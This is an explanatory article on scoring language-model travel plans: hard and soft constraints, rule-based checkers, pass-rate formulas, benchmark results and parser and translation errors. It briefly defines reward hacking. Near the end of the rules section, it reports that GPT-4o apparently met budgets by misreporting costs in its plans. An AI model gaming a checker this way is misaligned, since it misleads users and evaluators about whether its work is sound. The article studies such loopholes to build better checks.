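# Scoring open-ended plans with rules and language-model judges, and combining the scores into one reward

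## What is being scored, and what makes a constraint hard or soft?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can write plans such as a day-by-day travel itinerary, a shopping list that fits a budget, or the steps of a research project. A plan here is a structured answer to a request, and most requests have many acceptable answers. Researchers compare models' plans using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a method for scoring the answers. Travel is a common subject because an itinerary is of little use unless its flights, hotels, opening hours and costs are all compatible.

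Scoring usually relies on code, a language model, or both. A *rule-based check* is deterministic code that reads the structured plan and returns pass, fail or a number. For example, it can add up the prices and compare the total with the budget. A *judge* is a language model prompted to score a single plan (point-wise judging) or choose the better of two (pair-wise judging). Judges often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that may have weights. Many benchmarks then combine all the results into a single number, using a formula called the *aggregation*. Developers use this number to rank planners, and some also use it as a *reward*, which a training algorithm tries to increase by adjusting the model. Training can raise the reward without improving the plans, a failure called *reward hacking*.

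### Why there is no answer key

Some planning tests have an answer key, but their tasks must be restricted to allow one. For *NATURAL PLAN*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) wrote trip puzzles and added constraints until only one itinerary remained. A model's answer counts as right only if it matches that itinerary exactly. In one puzzle, a traveller has 14 days for London (4 days), Bucharest (5) and Reykjavik (7), wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14, and will take only direct flights, which link London with each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so the two flying days must each count towards two cities. London must come second because no direct flight joins Reykjavik and Bucharest, and Bucharest must come last because of the friend, so the only possible order is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest.

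*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 300,000 requests that users of a live travel-planning service made in one month. Users gave only the destinations and the length of the trip in 39.3% of requests, wrote a request in their own words in 38.3%, and ticked boxes on a detailed list of constraints in 22.4%. Thousands of good itineraries could satisfy a request that specifies only three days in Rome, so an answer key containing one of them would mark all the others wrong.

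The alternative is to score a plan by its properties. In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that tests with a single objective and a fixed correct answer miss much of what planning involves. Their benchmark has 1,225 requests and uses scripts to check whether a plan satisfies a list of constraints. They paid graduate students to write a reference plan for every request, to prove that at least one feasible plan exists, but the scripts don't compare a model's plan with the reference. The "gold" plan in *TREK* (2026), a more recent travel benchmark that uses no judge, serves a similar purpose. It earns full marks from the automatic checks, so a low score can't be due to an impossible task.

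Designers sometimes score a plan by its properties even when only one answer is right. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its databases so that each task has exactly one optimal solution. It scores shopping tasks by comparing the model's basket with the correct one, but scores travel tasks with code that checks properties of the itinerary. In *WorldTravel* (2026), ByteDance researchers blocked time slots and limited tickets, often until only one valid itinerary remained, and still wrote a separate check for each constraint. An exact-match test shows only that a plan is wrong, whereas property checks also show whether the problem was, for example, a late arrival or an incorrect sum.

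### Requirements and preferences

When plans are scored on their properties instead of against an answer key, someone has to decide how much each property counts. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that a plan must meet to be acceptable, whatever its other merits. A *soft constraint* is a quality that makes a plan better or worse by degrees.

The split between hard and soft constraints is much older than language models. In *An Incremental Constraint Solver*, Freeman-Benson, Maloney and Borning (1990) described software that keeps documents such as page layouts and drawings consistent while a user edits them. In their example, the blank space between the lines of a table must be greater than zero, and the whole table should preferably fit on one page. They call a solution admissible if it satisfies every required constraint. An admissible solution is best if no other admissible solution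 satisfies the preferences better. There can be several best solutions, either because the constraints leave some freedom or because two equally strong preferences conflict, and their solver then picks one arbitrarily. Holiday plans are hard to score against an answer key because they, too, can have several best solutions.

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, brought the same idea into PDDL, the standard language in which planning researchers describe problems to automatic planners. Any valid plan must satisfy the strong constraints. A soft constraint is one that the user would like the plan to satisfy but is prepared to give up, because it costs too much or clashes with something else. The user attaches a penalty weight to each soft constraint, and the planner looks for a valid plan $p$ with a low total

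$$\text{cost}(p) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(p),$$

where $v_i(p)$ counts the violations of preference $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. (The total can also include other costs, such as fuel or time.) In one of their examples three preferences have weights 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the preferences with weights 10 and 1 costs 11, and a plan that violates those with weights 5 and 1 costs 6, so the second plan is better. Each breaks two preferences. Only the weights separate them.

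The wording of a preference also affects how many violations are counted. The single preference "every tourist visits Paris" produces one violation no matter how many tourists miss Paris, but if there is a separate preference for each tourist, every one who misses it adds a violation.

Gerevini and Long also saw that a weighted sum makes it awkward to say that one thing should always come before another. The weight has to exceed any reduction the planner could make in the other terms, and the user may not know how large that is. For a constraint $C$ and a plan that takes time $t$, they instead minimise $v_C + (1 - 1/t)$. As long as $t$ is at least 1, the part in brackets stays below 1, so saving time can't make up for breaking $C$, and time only decides between plans with the same $v_C$.

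In PDDL3, a program can check soft constraints as rigorously as strong ones. For example, "no truck visits a city more than once" may be only a preference, but whether a plan satisfies it is still a matter of fact. Gerevini and Long also list several constraints that a user could declare either strong or soft without changing the condition itself, so the user decides how strict a constraint is.

Some hard constraints never appear in the request. Nobody asks for a plan that avoids museums on the days they are closed, or that keeps the traveller in one city at a time. A hard constraint that the user leaves unstated is a *commonsense constraint*, and a demand that the user writes down, such as a budget cap, is a *user-stated requirement*. The name "commonsense" is slightly misleading. It is common sense that closing days matter, but knowing that a particular museum closes on Mondays takes data.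 Zhang and colleagues make much the same distinction between explicit and implicit constraints, and they found the implicit ones harder for models to detect.

### Two questions that papers run together

Constraints can be classified by how much a violation matters and, separately, by how it can be detected. Together, these distinctions give four categories, and travel has examples of each.

| | Code can check it | It needs interpretation |
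|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | The museum is open during the visit | "Leave Tuesday free for my meeting" |
| **Soft** | Few changes of hotel | A good variety of sights |

Opening hours are an easy constraint to check. *WorldTravel* requires the whole visit to fall within the hours when the venue admits visitors, so code with the right data only needs to compare times.

Hotel changes can be counted too, but a needless move across town is only a nuisance. Qu and colleagues score each plan as one minus the share of hotel nights that involve an unnecessary switch, so a plan with one such switch in four nights scores 0.75.

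Variety is harder to define. Code could measure it partly by counting categories of attraction, but an itinerary full of temples may be exactly right for a town famous for its temples. Qu and colleagues therefore have a judge rate the plan's variety from 1 to 5, and their prompt allows leniency where a destination's main attractions are all of one type.

One user of the service that Qu and colleagues studied asked for a trip around Beijing, and said they had a meeting all the next day and wanted to rest on Thursday. The researchers gave requests like this to a solver that first translates them into formal rules. For the day of the meeting, the translation required every attraction to come from a list whose only entry was "Meeting". No attraction in the database has that name, so the solver reported that no plan could satisfy the request, whereas a person would have left the day empty.

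Once somebody has interpreted the sentence correctly, though, it is easy to check whether the plan has any activities on that day. The interpretation can happen once, when the request comes in, and code can then check every plan. The boundary between the two columns therefore depends on how well requests are translated into code, and some demands ("nothing that would tire my mother") will probably stay in the right-hand column for a long time.

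*TripScore* treats a free-form request like this one as a preference, which a judge rates. The rating counts only after the plan passes the *feasibility gate*, which withholds credit for quality until the plan meets the format and commonsense constraints. A plan that fills the day of the meeting with sightseeing can therefore pass the gate and lose only part of its quality score, and good marks on other criteria can make up some of the loss (*compensation*). Missing the meeting may well be worse for the traveller than finding a museum shut, but the formula penalizes it less, most likely because only the judge could assess the request.

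### What different papers mean by "hard"

The label "hard constraint" doesn't always show which constraints a plan must satisfy. In *TravelPlanner*, Xie and colleagues reserve the term for what the user asks for, namely budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport, and list eight commonsense constraints separately. Both groups are equally strict under the benchmark's headline measure, the *final pass rate*, which is the share of plans that satisfy every checked constraint. An itinerary that visits the same attraction twice therefore fails, as does one that breaks the budget. Qu and colleagues also use code to check a nearly identical condition, but they classify it as a soft constraint, so a repeated attraction only lowers the plan's score.

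In *Trip+* (2026), a hard constraint is again a user requirement that the plan has to meet, and each one has its own deterministic checker. *WorldTravel* uses the term in a third way, for constraints on timing: entry slots, opening hours, minimum lengths of visit, and travel between stops. Getting the total price right and booking the correct hotel are soft constraints, even when the user has named the hotel. Code checks all of these, and each has a right answer, but the soft constraints count only once the timetable works.

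Research on instruction following, which trains and tests models on requests such as "answer in under 200 words, in a formal tone", divides the table by how each constraint is checked. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls a constraint hard if simple rules can verify it, as with length or a required keyword, and soft if checking it takes a judgement about meaning, as with style. The response is supposed to satisfy all of them, so calling a constraint soft does not imply that violating it matters less. Under this definition, the labels in the travel example are reversed, so the number of hotel changes is a hard constraint and the meeting is a soft one.

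*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) most openly ties a constraint's strictness to the way it is checked. Users type their own constraints and label each one hard or soft, depending on how strict it is. The system checks the hard constraints with model checking, an exhaustive logical test of whether the plan can break a formal rule, and sends the soft ones to a language-model judge. There is a decent case for this, since the violations that matter most get the most dependable check, and people find it easier to choose between two labels than to set the numerical weights that had confused users of earlier systems. In the paper's studies, participants found the planner more useful and more satisfying when both types were available.

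But pairing hard constraints with a model checker and soft ones with a judge works best in two of the four cells. If the user calls a limit on hotel changes soft, it goes to a judge, although code could count the changes. The meeting goes to the model checker, and the result then depends on whether a language model has translated the constraint correctly. Even their own example of a soft constraint, a relaxing pace, doesn't necessarily need a judge, because Qu and colleagues score a trip's pace with code that counts each day's hours of activity. The older usage in PDDL3 is cleaner because "strong" and "soft" describe only importance, and the method of checking is a separate choice.

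### Plan A and Plan B

An invented example shows why the choice matters. A traveller asks for four days in a city, Sunday to Wednesday, for no more than €1,200, and adds, "Leave Tuesday free for my meeting."

Plan A offers six visits over the three free days, five to small picture galleries within a few streets of the hotel and one to a park. Every gallery is open when the traveller arrives. The plan is feasible, but it is dull because it leaves out the castle, the harbour and everything else the city is known for.

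Plan B also has six visits. It includes the castle, a covered market, a boat trip round the harbour, an evening concert and a walk up to a viewpoint, and it schedules the city's main museum for most of Monday, when the museum is closed.

Both plans use one hotel throughout, stay within the budget and keep Tuesday empty, so they differ only in their appeal and in that one visit. Plan A satisfies every hard constraint but does poorly on variety, which is a soft constraint. Plan B is more varied, but it violates a commonsense constraint that code can check quickly. A traveller who read Plan B carefully would probably swap Monday with Wednesday and prefer it to Plan A. A booking program that followed Plan B exactly as written would buy tickets for a day when the venue is closed.

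## What can rules check, and how?

A program can detect that Plan B includes a visit to a closed museum if it has the plan in a machine-readable form and the museum's opening hours. Most of the work in rule-based evaluation goes into supplying these two inputs, and the checks are usually short.

### One check, step by step

The plan has to be structured data, with separate fields for each activity's name, type, date, start, end and price. Some benchmarks require the planner to write this format itself, and others use a language model to convert the planner's prose. A program then looks up each name in a frozen database, a fixed copy of the flights, hotels and venues available to the planner. Finally, it runs one function per constraint, each of which returns pass or fail.

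The database in *DeepPlanning* has everything that an opening-hours check needs. It gives each attraction an opening time, a closing time, any regular closing days, and a minimum and maximum length of visit. In one sample itinerary the traveller reaches Nanjing Museum at 08:37, waits until it opens at 09:00, and stays until 12:30. In pseudocode, a check on such a visit could look like this:

```
function check_opening_hours(visit, database):
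    venue = database.find(visit.city, visit.name)
    if venue does not exist:
        return FAIL, "no such attraction in this city"
    if weekday(visit.date) is in venue.closing_days:
        return FAIL, "closed on this day of the week"
    if visit.start < venue.opening_time:
        return FAIL, "visit starts before opening time"
    if visit.end > venue.closing_time:
        return FAIL, "visit ends after closing time"
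    return PASS
```

Suppose Plan B schedules the museum visit from 10:00 to 16:00 on Monday. The function looks up the museum's record, finds Monday among the closing days, and returns "closed on this day of the week". If the traveller moves the visit to Wednesday, the function returns a pass, as long as the museum is open from 10:00 to 16:00 that day.

A rule can check only what the plan or the database has a field for. Plans in *TravelPlanner* list each day's attractions without visiting times, and the attraction records contain names, addresses and coordinates but no opening hours. Plan B's Monday visit would therefore pass.

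Xie and colleagues froze their database so that every planner would have the same information, whenever it was tested. The database has almost four million records, nearly all of them flights from March 2022. Some of the contents are artificial. Each flight's price is its distance multiplied by a random number between 0.2 and 0.5, and the restaurants, which come from a public dataset, are assigned to cities at random. A plan that passes is consistent with this database, but a traveller might not find its restaurants in the real city.

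### The thirteen constraints in TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* has eight commonsense constraints and five types of user-stated requirement. The table gives the pass rates of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers tested in 2024, on the hardest group of requests. The researchers supplied the necessary information, so the model did not have to search for it.

| Constraint | What the plan must do | Pass rate |
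|---|---|---|
| **Commonsense** | | |
| Within sandbox | Use only items from the database | 79.3% |
| Complete information | Include everything essential, such as a place to sleep | 96.2% |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city | 82.4% |
| Reasonable city route | Change cities in a sensible order | 99.1% |
| Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant | 87.8% |
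| Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction | 100% |
| Non-conflicting transport | Avoid combinations such as flying and driving one's own car | 87.5% |
| Minimum nights | Stay at least as long as the accommodation requires | 30.1% |
| **User-stated** | | |
| Budget | Keep the whole trip within the stated sum | 25.1% |
| Room rule | Choose rooms that allow, for example, pets or children | 43.6% |
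| Room type | Book, for example, an entire home or a private room | 56.7% |
| Cuisine | Include the cuisines requested | 46.7% |
| Transport | Respect "no flights" or "no self-driving" | 77.5% |

The model did worst on the budget and the minimum stay, which both depend on the whole itinerary. A traveler who spends only two nights in a city can't book a cheap flat that requires three, and a dinner that looks affordable may push the total over the limit.

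If the eight commonsense checks were independent, multiplying their pass rates would give only a 14% chance of passing all of them, even though most of the individual rates are fairly high. Including the budget would reduce that chance to less than 4%. The model actually satisfied every constraint in 2.2% of these requests.

### Micro, macro and final pass rates

Because the rates for single constraints and for whole plans differ so much, Xie and colleagues report both. Let $P$ be the set of plans and $C_p$ the constraints that apply to plan $p$. The *micro pass rate* is the share of individual checks that succeed:

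$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ passes } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *macro pass rate* is the share of plans that pass every check in the group:

$$\text{macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ passes every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

The benchmark calculates both rates separately for commonsense constraints and user-stated requirements. The final pass rate uses the same formula as the macro rate, but with both groups included in $C_p$.

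Here is an invented example with four plans, whose users make different numbers of demands:

| Plan | Commonsense checks passed | User-stated checks passed | Passes everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 3 | No |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 | No |
| 4 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 1 | No |

For the commonsense constraints, the micro rate is 30/32, or 94%, and the macro rate is 2/4, or 50%. For the user-stated requirements, the micro rate is 7/8, or 88%, and the macro rate is 3/4, or 75%. Only one of the four plans passes everything, so the final pass rate is 25%. The final rate cannot exceed the lower of the two macro rates, and it is often well below both because some plans fail only the commonsense constraints and others fail only the user-stated requirements.

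The micro rate also gives more weight to users who state more requirements. Plan 2 contributes three of the eight user-stated checks, and Plan 1 contributes one.

A simple baseline shows why the final pass rate is the main measure. Xie and colleagues wrote a greedy program, with no language model, that always chooses the cheapest transport, restaurant and accommodation. It met all the user-stated requirements in 31.8% of the test requests, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo when the model had the necessary information. But none of the program's plans passed all the commonsense checks, so its final pass rate was zero. The plans may have failed because always choosing the cheapest restaurant means eating there every day.

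### How well planners do

The best-known result from *TravelPlanner* is GPT-4's final pass rate of 0.6% on the full task, in which the model had to find flights, hotels and restaurants with search tools before planning. The rate rose to 4.4% when GPT-4 received this information up front. These results date from early 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

Systems score far higher when they use a solver, a program that searches systematically for a solution to a set of formal constraints. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a system by Hao and colleagues in which a language model extracts the constraints from the request and a solver constructs the plan. That system reached 97% on *TravelPlanner*. Another solver-based system, TTG, scored 91.7% on the 180 validation requests.

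These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 0.6%, because a solver does the part of the task that language models found hardest. The requests also suit solvers, because Xie and colleagues generated each one by filling in a form with fields such as budget, room type and cuisine, and then asking GPT-4 to rewrite the form as a sentence. A system can recover the constraints mostly by filling in the form again. Shao and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on templates like this are close to saturated.

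Xie and colleagues also encouraged developers to train models on the checker's feedback. Developers have since trained several planners, including Planner-R1, with reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a model on a reward.

Qu and colleagues tested all these approaches on one benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer, although their planners received the relevant information instead of having to search for it. The table shows the share of plans that passed every format and commonsense check, calculated by multiplying the two pass rates in the paper. "Form-like" requests give a destination, a trip length and preferences from a fixed list, while "free-form" requests are in the user's own words.

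| Planner | Form-like requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 76% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, revising after feedback from the checks | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, before training | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B after reinforcement learning | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 with a solver adapted from *ChinaTravel* | 57% | 2% |

Using the solver lowered GPT-5.4's pass rate on both kinds of request and hardly ever led to a usable plan on free-form requests. The request for a day with a "Meeting" at an attraction of that name was one of these failures. A 97% score on *TravelPlanner* is good evidence that a solver can satisfy constraints given in the right form, but weak evidence that the system can work out what a person wants.

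### Building new checks from small parts

A benchmark with five fixed types of requirement also limits what users can ask for. The checker in *TravelPlanner* can compare the total cost with a budget, but it has no check for "spend no more than 1,000 yuan on meals". The plan already lists the meals and their prices, so a rule could check this, but someone would have to write a new function for it and for each further unusual request.

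Shao and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a small formal language. It has 35 basic functions, most of which read a single fact from the plan, such as an activity's type, cost or start time. Authors combine these functions using arithmetic, comparisons, loops, set operations and the words "and", "or" and "not". The language uses the syntax of Python, a common programming language, so running the expression is all it takes to check a plan. The limit on meals becomes:

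```
dining_cost = 0
for activity in allactivities(plan):
    if activity_type(activity) in ["breakfast", "lunch", "dinner"]:
        dining_cost += activity_cost(activity)
result = (dining_cost <= 1000)
```

The loop goes through every activity, picks out the meals and adds up their costs. The last line compares the sum with the limit and returns true or false. Changing the list of types to "attraction" would make this a limit on entrance fees without needing a new function.

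The same parts can express the request from the traveller with Plans A and B. The trip starts on a Sunday, so "Leave Tuesday free for my meeting" concerns the third day:

```
result = True
for activity in dayactivities(plan, 3):
    if activity_type(activity) == "attraction":
        result = False
```

This version allows breakfast and a hotel on Tuesday but no sightseeing, which is probably what the traveller meant.

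To support a new concept, such as "prefer scenic routes", a developer would add a scenic rating to the database and write a function that reads it. The existing loops and comparisons would then work with the new function.

Shao and colleagues used questionnaires to collect requests from people and find out how much variety the language needed to handle. The 1,000 requests in the main test set contain 100 types of constraint, 85 of which do not occur in the synthetic requests that the researchers had generated earlier. For example, people asked to be home by a certain time or to limit the cost of trains. *TravelPlanner* has only ten combinations of constraints.

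Besides meeting the user's demands, every plan must satisfy 25 environmental constraints, which correspond roughly to commonsense constraints. For instance, lunch must be between 11:00 and 14:00, and a party of five needs two taxis because each holds four people. The checker also compares prices, train numbers and opening hours with the database.

These requests were much harder for planners. TTG, which had passed 91.7% of the validation requests in *TravelPlanner*, passed 1.3% of 154 requests written by people. Computation was part of the problem, since a two-day trip produced about 600,000 constraints even after the researchers cut the options to 22 places and divided the day into one-hour slots. The best result for a language model without a solver was 2.6%.

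The researchers' own system, which translates a request into the formal language and then searches for a plan, produced a passing plan for 37.0% of requests. This rose to 45.4% when the search used the benchmark's own formal version of each request instead of the system's translation. Translation errors therefore explain some of the failures, but the search, limited to five minutes, left more than half of the requests unsolved even with the right constraints.

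When a request had a structure that the models had already seen, their translation had the correct structure 93% of the time, but this fell to 12% for new structures. These errors affect the planner more than the score, because the evaluation uses the formal constraints that come with the benchmark rather than the planner's translation.

### Writing the check before the request

*ChinaTravel* starts with a real user's sentence and derives the formal version from it. Zhang and colleagues do the reverse. They start with a departure city, a destination and dates, then draw requirements from a pool, such as a flight that leaves after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant near an attraction. A program turns each requirement into a code check. A language model then writes the conversational request, which human experts review. Because the checks are created before the request, they can't be based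 on a misreading of it.

The disadvantage of these synthetic requests is that they may differ from those of real users, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The human requests in *ChinaTravel* suggest that the difference could be large.

Besides the user's requirements, *DeepPlanning* has 21 commonsense checkpoints in eight groups:

- **Route:** the trip has the right number of days, returns to its starting point, and has no gaps between cities.
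- **Database:** the accommodation, attractions, meals and transport all exist in the records.
- **Daily structure:** the accommodation is traceable, each day ends there, and the plan includes the essential meals and attractions.
- **Timing:** activities don't overlap, and there is enough time to get from one to the next.
- **Business hours:** visits and meals fall within opening hours, and no visit falls on a closing day.
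- **Duration:** visits and meals are neither too short nor too long.
- **Cost:** the sums are correct.
- **Variety:** neither the meals nor the attractions are repetitive.

A group passes only if all of its checkpoints succeed. The planner's instructions state many of the rules, for example that a traveller needs at least 30 to 45 minutes between landing and setting off again, and that a meal must last one to two hours. A 50-minute lunch therefore fails, even though most travellers would consider it possible.

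In January 2026 the best planner was GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Its average commonsense score was 88.5%, and it met all of the user's requirements in 83.3% of tasks, but only 35.0% of its plans were correct in every respect. Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 22.7%, and many of the other models scored below 5%. Newer models may do much better. GPT-4-Turbo showed the same gap between individual checks and complete plans on *TravelPlanner* two years earlier, though its scores were much lower and the task was easier.

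Zhang and colleagues then sorted the errors in 80 failed travel plans written by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common error, with 101 cases, was failing to combine individually reasonable decisions into a coherent whole. GPT-5.2 may have avoided some of these errors by checking more, as it made about 224 tool calls per task.

### Grading soft qualities with rules

The rules so far return pass or fail, but code can also return a number. Qu and colleagues score five of their seven general quality measures this way and leave the other two, the coverage of famous landmarks and the variety of attractions, to a judge.

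*Schedule density* measures whether the days are reasonably full. If $D$ is the number of days and $d_v$ is the set of days with less than 4 or more than 10 hours of activities, the score is

$$S_{\text{schedule}} = 1 - \frac{|d_v|}{D}.$$

Suppose Plan B has 7 hours of activities on Sunday, 8 on Monday, none on Tuesday and 6 on Wednesday. Tuesday falls below the minimum, so the plan scores $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. If Plan A has 5, 5, 0 and 3 hours, both Tuesday and Wednesday fall below the minimum and it scores 0.5. The ranking is sensible, since Plan A has rather little in it. But both plans lose 0.25 for leaving Tuesday free, even though the traveller asked for that. A plan would avoid this penalty if it listed the meeting as an activity with its own hours, or if the rule had an exception.

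*Location clustering* measures whether the traveller visits nearby places together:

$$S_{\text{location}} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of activities. To find $k$, the program ranks all pairs of activities in the itinerary by distance and takes the farthest 20%. It then counts how many of those pairs the traveller visits one after the other on the same day.

Plan A has six activities, which form 15 pairs, so the farthest 20% is three pairs. Five of the activities are galleries close to the hotel. If the park is across town, each of the three farthest pairs consists of the park and a gallery. If the traveller goes directly from one of those three galleries to the park on Monday, then $k = 1$ and the score is $1 - 1/6$, or about 0.83.

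Because the program compares distances only within the same itinerary, doubling every distance would leave the score unchanged. Even a trip confined to a few streets has a farthest 20%, so it can lose points for a five-minute walk. The score is useful for judging the order of a given set of visits, but not for comparing the amount of travel in different plans.

The rules for personal preferences also use substitutes that are easy to count. For a "cost-effective" trip, Qu and colleagues measure the share of nights in hotels with no more than two stars, so a heavily discounted four-star hotel counts against the plan. They score physical effort by giving one point each to hiking, climbing a mountain and visiting a theme park, and two points to cycling. A day counts as strenuous if it has more than two points, or if the traveller exerts themselves two days in a row. A single day of cycling therefore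 counts as only moderate, however long the ride.

The score for pace has a little more gradation. A user who wants a moderate pace should have 6 to 8 hours of activities a day. A day in that range scores 1, a day that misses it by less than two hours scores 0.5, and any other day scores 0. Small changes in the plan can still make the score jump at these boundaries.

Shao and colleagues avoid the jumps by setting no boundaries. A preference in their formal language is an expression that returns a quantity, such as the number of attractions, the cost of hotels or the time spent travelling between sights. The better plan has more or less of that quantity, depending on the preference. Qu and colleagues report that TripCraft, a 2025 benchmark for finely timed itineraries, also keeps its quality scores separate.

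Separate quantities are easy to interpret, but one may improve while another gets worse. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues gave their planner two written preferences, for lower hotel costs and for less travel time within the city. Hotel costs were 59% lower than in plans made without these preferences, and travel time was 48% higher. Code measured both changes exactly, but whether the saving was worth the extra time depends on the traveller.

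### Repeatable scores and named faults

The main advantage of these checks is that they always return the same result for the same structured plan and database. Differences in score between runs therefore come from the planner or from the language model that converts its prose. Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times and averaged the scores, because a planner may write a different itinerary each time.

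A failed check also identifies the fault. A message such as "Closed on this day of the week" is much more useful to a planner than a score of 0.6. In a method called LLM-Modulo, a program checks the plan and returns a list of errors, the language model uses the list to revise the plan, and the cycle repeats. This feedback raised GPT-5.4 from 76% to 85% on form-like requests in Qu and colleagues' benchmark, with at most three rounds of revision.

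The method was much less effective on the longer and more detailed plans in *ChinaTravel*. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 received ten rounds of feedback, but after three to five rounds they corrected at most one error per round. Smaller models corrected more errors but also introduced new ones. On the requests written by people, even GPT-4o ended with only 3.2% of plans passing every check. An error message identifies a conflict but doesn't show how to resolve it, and moving the museum to Wednesday may displace something else.

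Rules also prevent a planner from raising its score through writing style. A judge may prefer confident wording or a longer description, but the opening-hours function doesn't read the description. For this reason, Qu and colleagues left the judge out of the reward when they trained their planners.

Code can also have loopholes. The cost function in *ChinaTravel* reads prices from the plan itself, so a planner could meet any budget by understating them. In one test on easy requests, 70.6% of GPT-4o's plans met all of the user's requirements, but none met all of the environmental constraints. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model was taking shortcuts, such as misreporting costs. A separate function in their checker catches false prices by comparing them with the database.

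## What do rule-based checks miss or get wrong?

Code always returns the same verdict on the same plan, but that verdict can be wrong. A check makes a *false rejection* when it fails a plan that the traveller would have accepted, and a *false acceptance* when it passes a plan that breaks the requirement. *Missing coverage* means that no check tests a property that matters.

*DeepPlanning* fails a plan for a 50-minute lunch, which most travellers would call a false rejection.

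The budget check in *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose planners must find their facts in a frozen collection of web pages, can wrongly accept plans that are over budget. The sample code for this check adds up transport, hotels and tickets, and compares the sum with 1.5 times the budget. A plan that costs $3,000 before meals could therefore pass for a traveller with $2,000. Some tolerance is reasonable when web pages disagree about prices, but 50% is a lot.

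A budget check can also use the wrong number. *TravelEval* (2026), another travel benchmark, describes an itinerary with a stated total of 2,930 yuan against a budget of 3,000. Its items added up to 5,420 yuan, and the flights alone cost 4,000. A budget check would wrongly pass this plan if it used the stated total instead of adding up the items.

*CRAFT* (2026), which presents a route-planning system, leaves *TravelPlanner* and *ChinaTravel* out of its tests because both look up travel times in a table. A system could get a perfect score on either without producing a route. *TREK* points out that every request in *TravelPlanner* has a solution, so the benchmark can't show whether a planner would notice an impossible request.

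### Language models inside the rule-based score

In *DeepPlanning*, a language model, Qwen-Plus-2507, converts the planners' prose itineraries into structured fields before any rule runs, even though Zhang and colleagues chose code so that no language model would do the scoring. Xie and colleagues also used a language model for *TravelPlanner*. According to a footnote, GPT-4-Turbo extracted the transport, restaurants, attractions and accommodation from each plan. *ItinBench* (2026), a more recent travel benchmark, also has an extraction prompt.

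The rules run on the parser's output, so a parsing mistake can count against the planner. In the itinerary where the traveler reaches Nanjing Museum at 08:37 and waits for it to open at 09:00, a parser might record 08:37 as the start of the visit. The opening-hours check would then fail a correct plan. A parser could also hide a planner's mistake, for example by filling in a date that the plan left out.

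Neither team gives an error rate for the parser where it describes its scoring. The closest measurement, in *VeriTrip*, is for web pages rather than plans. Xu and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from their pages, and people checked every entry. When two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted the same fields from 1,000 documents, at least 96.8% of their numbers matched the checked entries exactly.

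Even a small error rate per number can affect many plans, because an itinerary contains many numbers. If a parser got each one right 96.8% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would parse only 27% of plans with 40 times and prices without a mistake. This must be too pessimistic for *DeepPlanning*, since 35.0% of GPT-5.2's plans passed every check. Itineraries are also usually tidier than web pages, which should make them easier to parse. But even at 99.5% accuracy per number, the parser would introduce at least one wrong value into 18% of perfect plans of that size. Researchers could measure the real rate fairly easily by structuring a hundred itineraries by hand and comparing the results with the parser's.

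They could also do without the parser. *Planner-R1* (2025) requires the planner to write its itinerary in JSON, a standard data format, with one object per day and fields for the city, transport, attractions, accommodation and three meals. *VeriTrip* also requires JSON, and stops assessing any output that a program can't read. This shifts the risk of error from the parser to the planner, since a good trip with a misplaced bracket scores nothing.

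Small models may lose a lot of points this way. Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, passed all the format checks on only 27% of form-like requests, but 95% of the plans that passed also passed the commonsense checks. However, the format checks also catch invented venues and mismatched names and ID numbers, so not all of these failures are punctuation errors.

### From a sentence to a rule

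Some systems also use a language model to turn the user's request into formal constraints. When Qu and colleagues tested the solver adapted from *ChinaTravel*, they described three requests that the model translated incorrectly. In one, the traveller had a meeting in Beijing, and the solver looked for an attraction called "Meeting".

Another user wanted three days in Jiuzhaigou, a scenic area in China, and asked for "Jiuzhaigou hotels". The translation required a hotel named exactly "Jiuzhaigou". Hotels in the database have names like "InterContinental Resort Jiuzhaigou Paradise", so none qualified.

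The last user was leaving from Guangzhou and wanted to spend a night on the train. The translation accepted any train that left at 23:00 or later, or arrived by 06:00. The table applies this rule to four trains. The second train is Qu and colleagues' example, and the others are invented.

| Train | A night on board? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23:30 to 07:00 | Yes | Pass |
| 20:00 to 08:00 | Yes | Fail |
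| 00:30 to 07:30 | Yes | Fail |
| 04:30 to 05:45 | No | Pass |

These are failures of a solver, which builds plans. They don't affect the scores in *TripScore*, because a judge rates how well a plan meets a free-form request. But each translation is an expression that is true or false for a given plan, like the checks in *ChinaTravel*. If a benchmark designer had a language model write a check from the user's sentence, the check could easily contain the same mistake. The hotel rule would then fail every plan, including the ones the user wanted, and the train rule would pass some plans it should fail and fail some it should pass.

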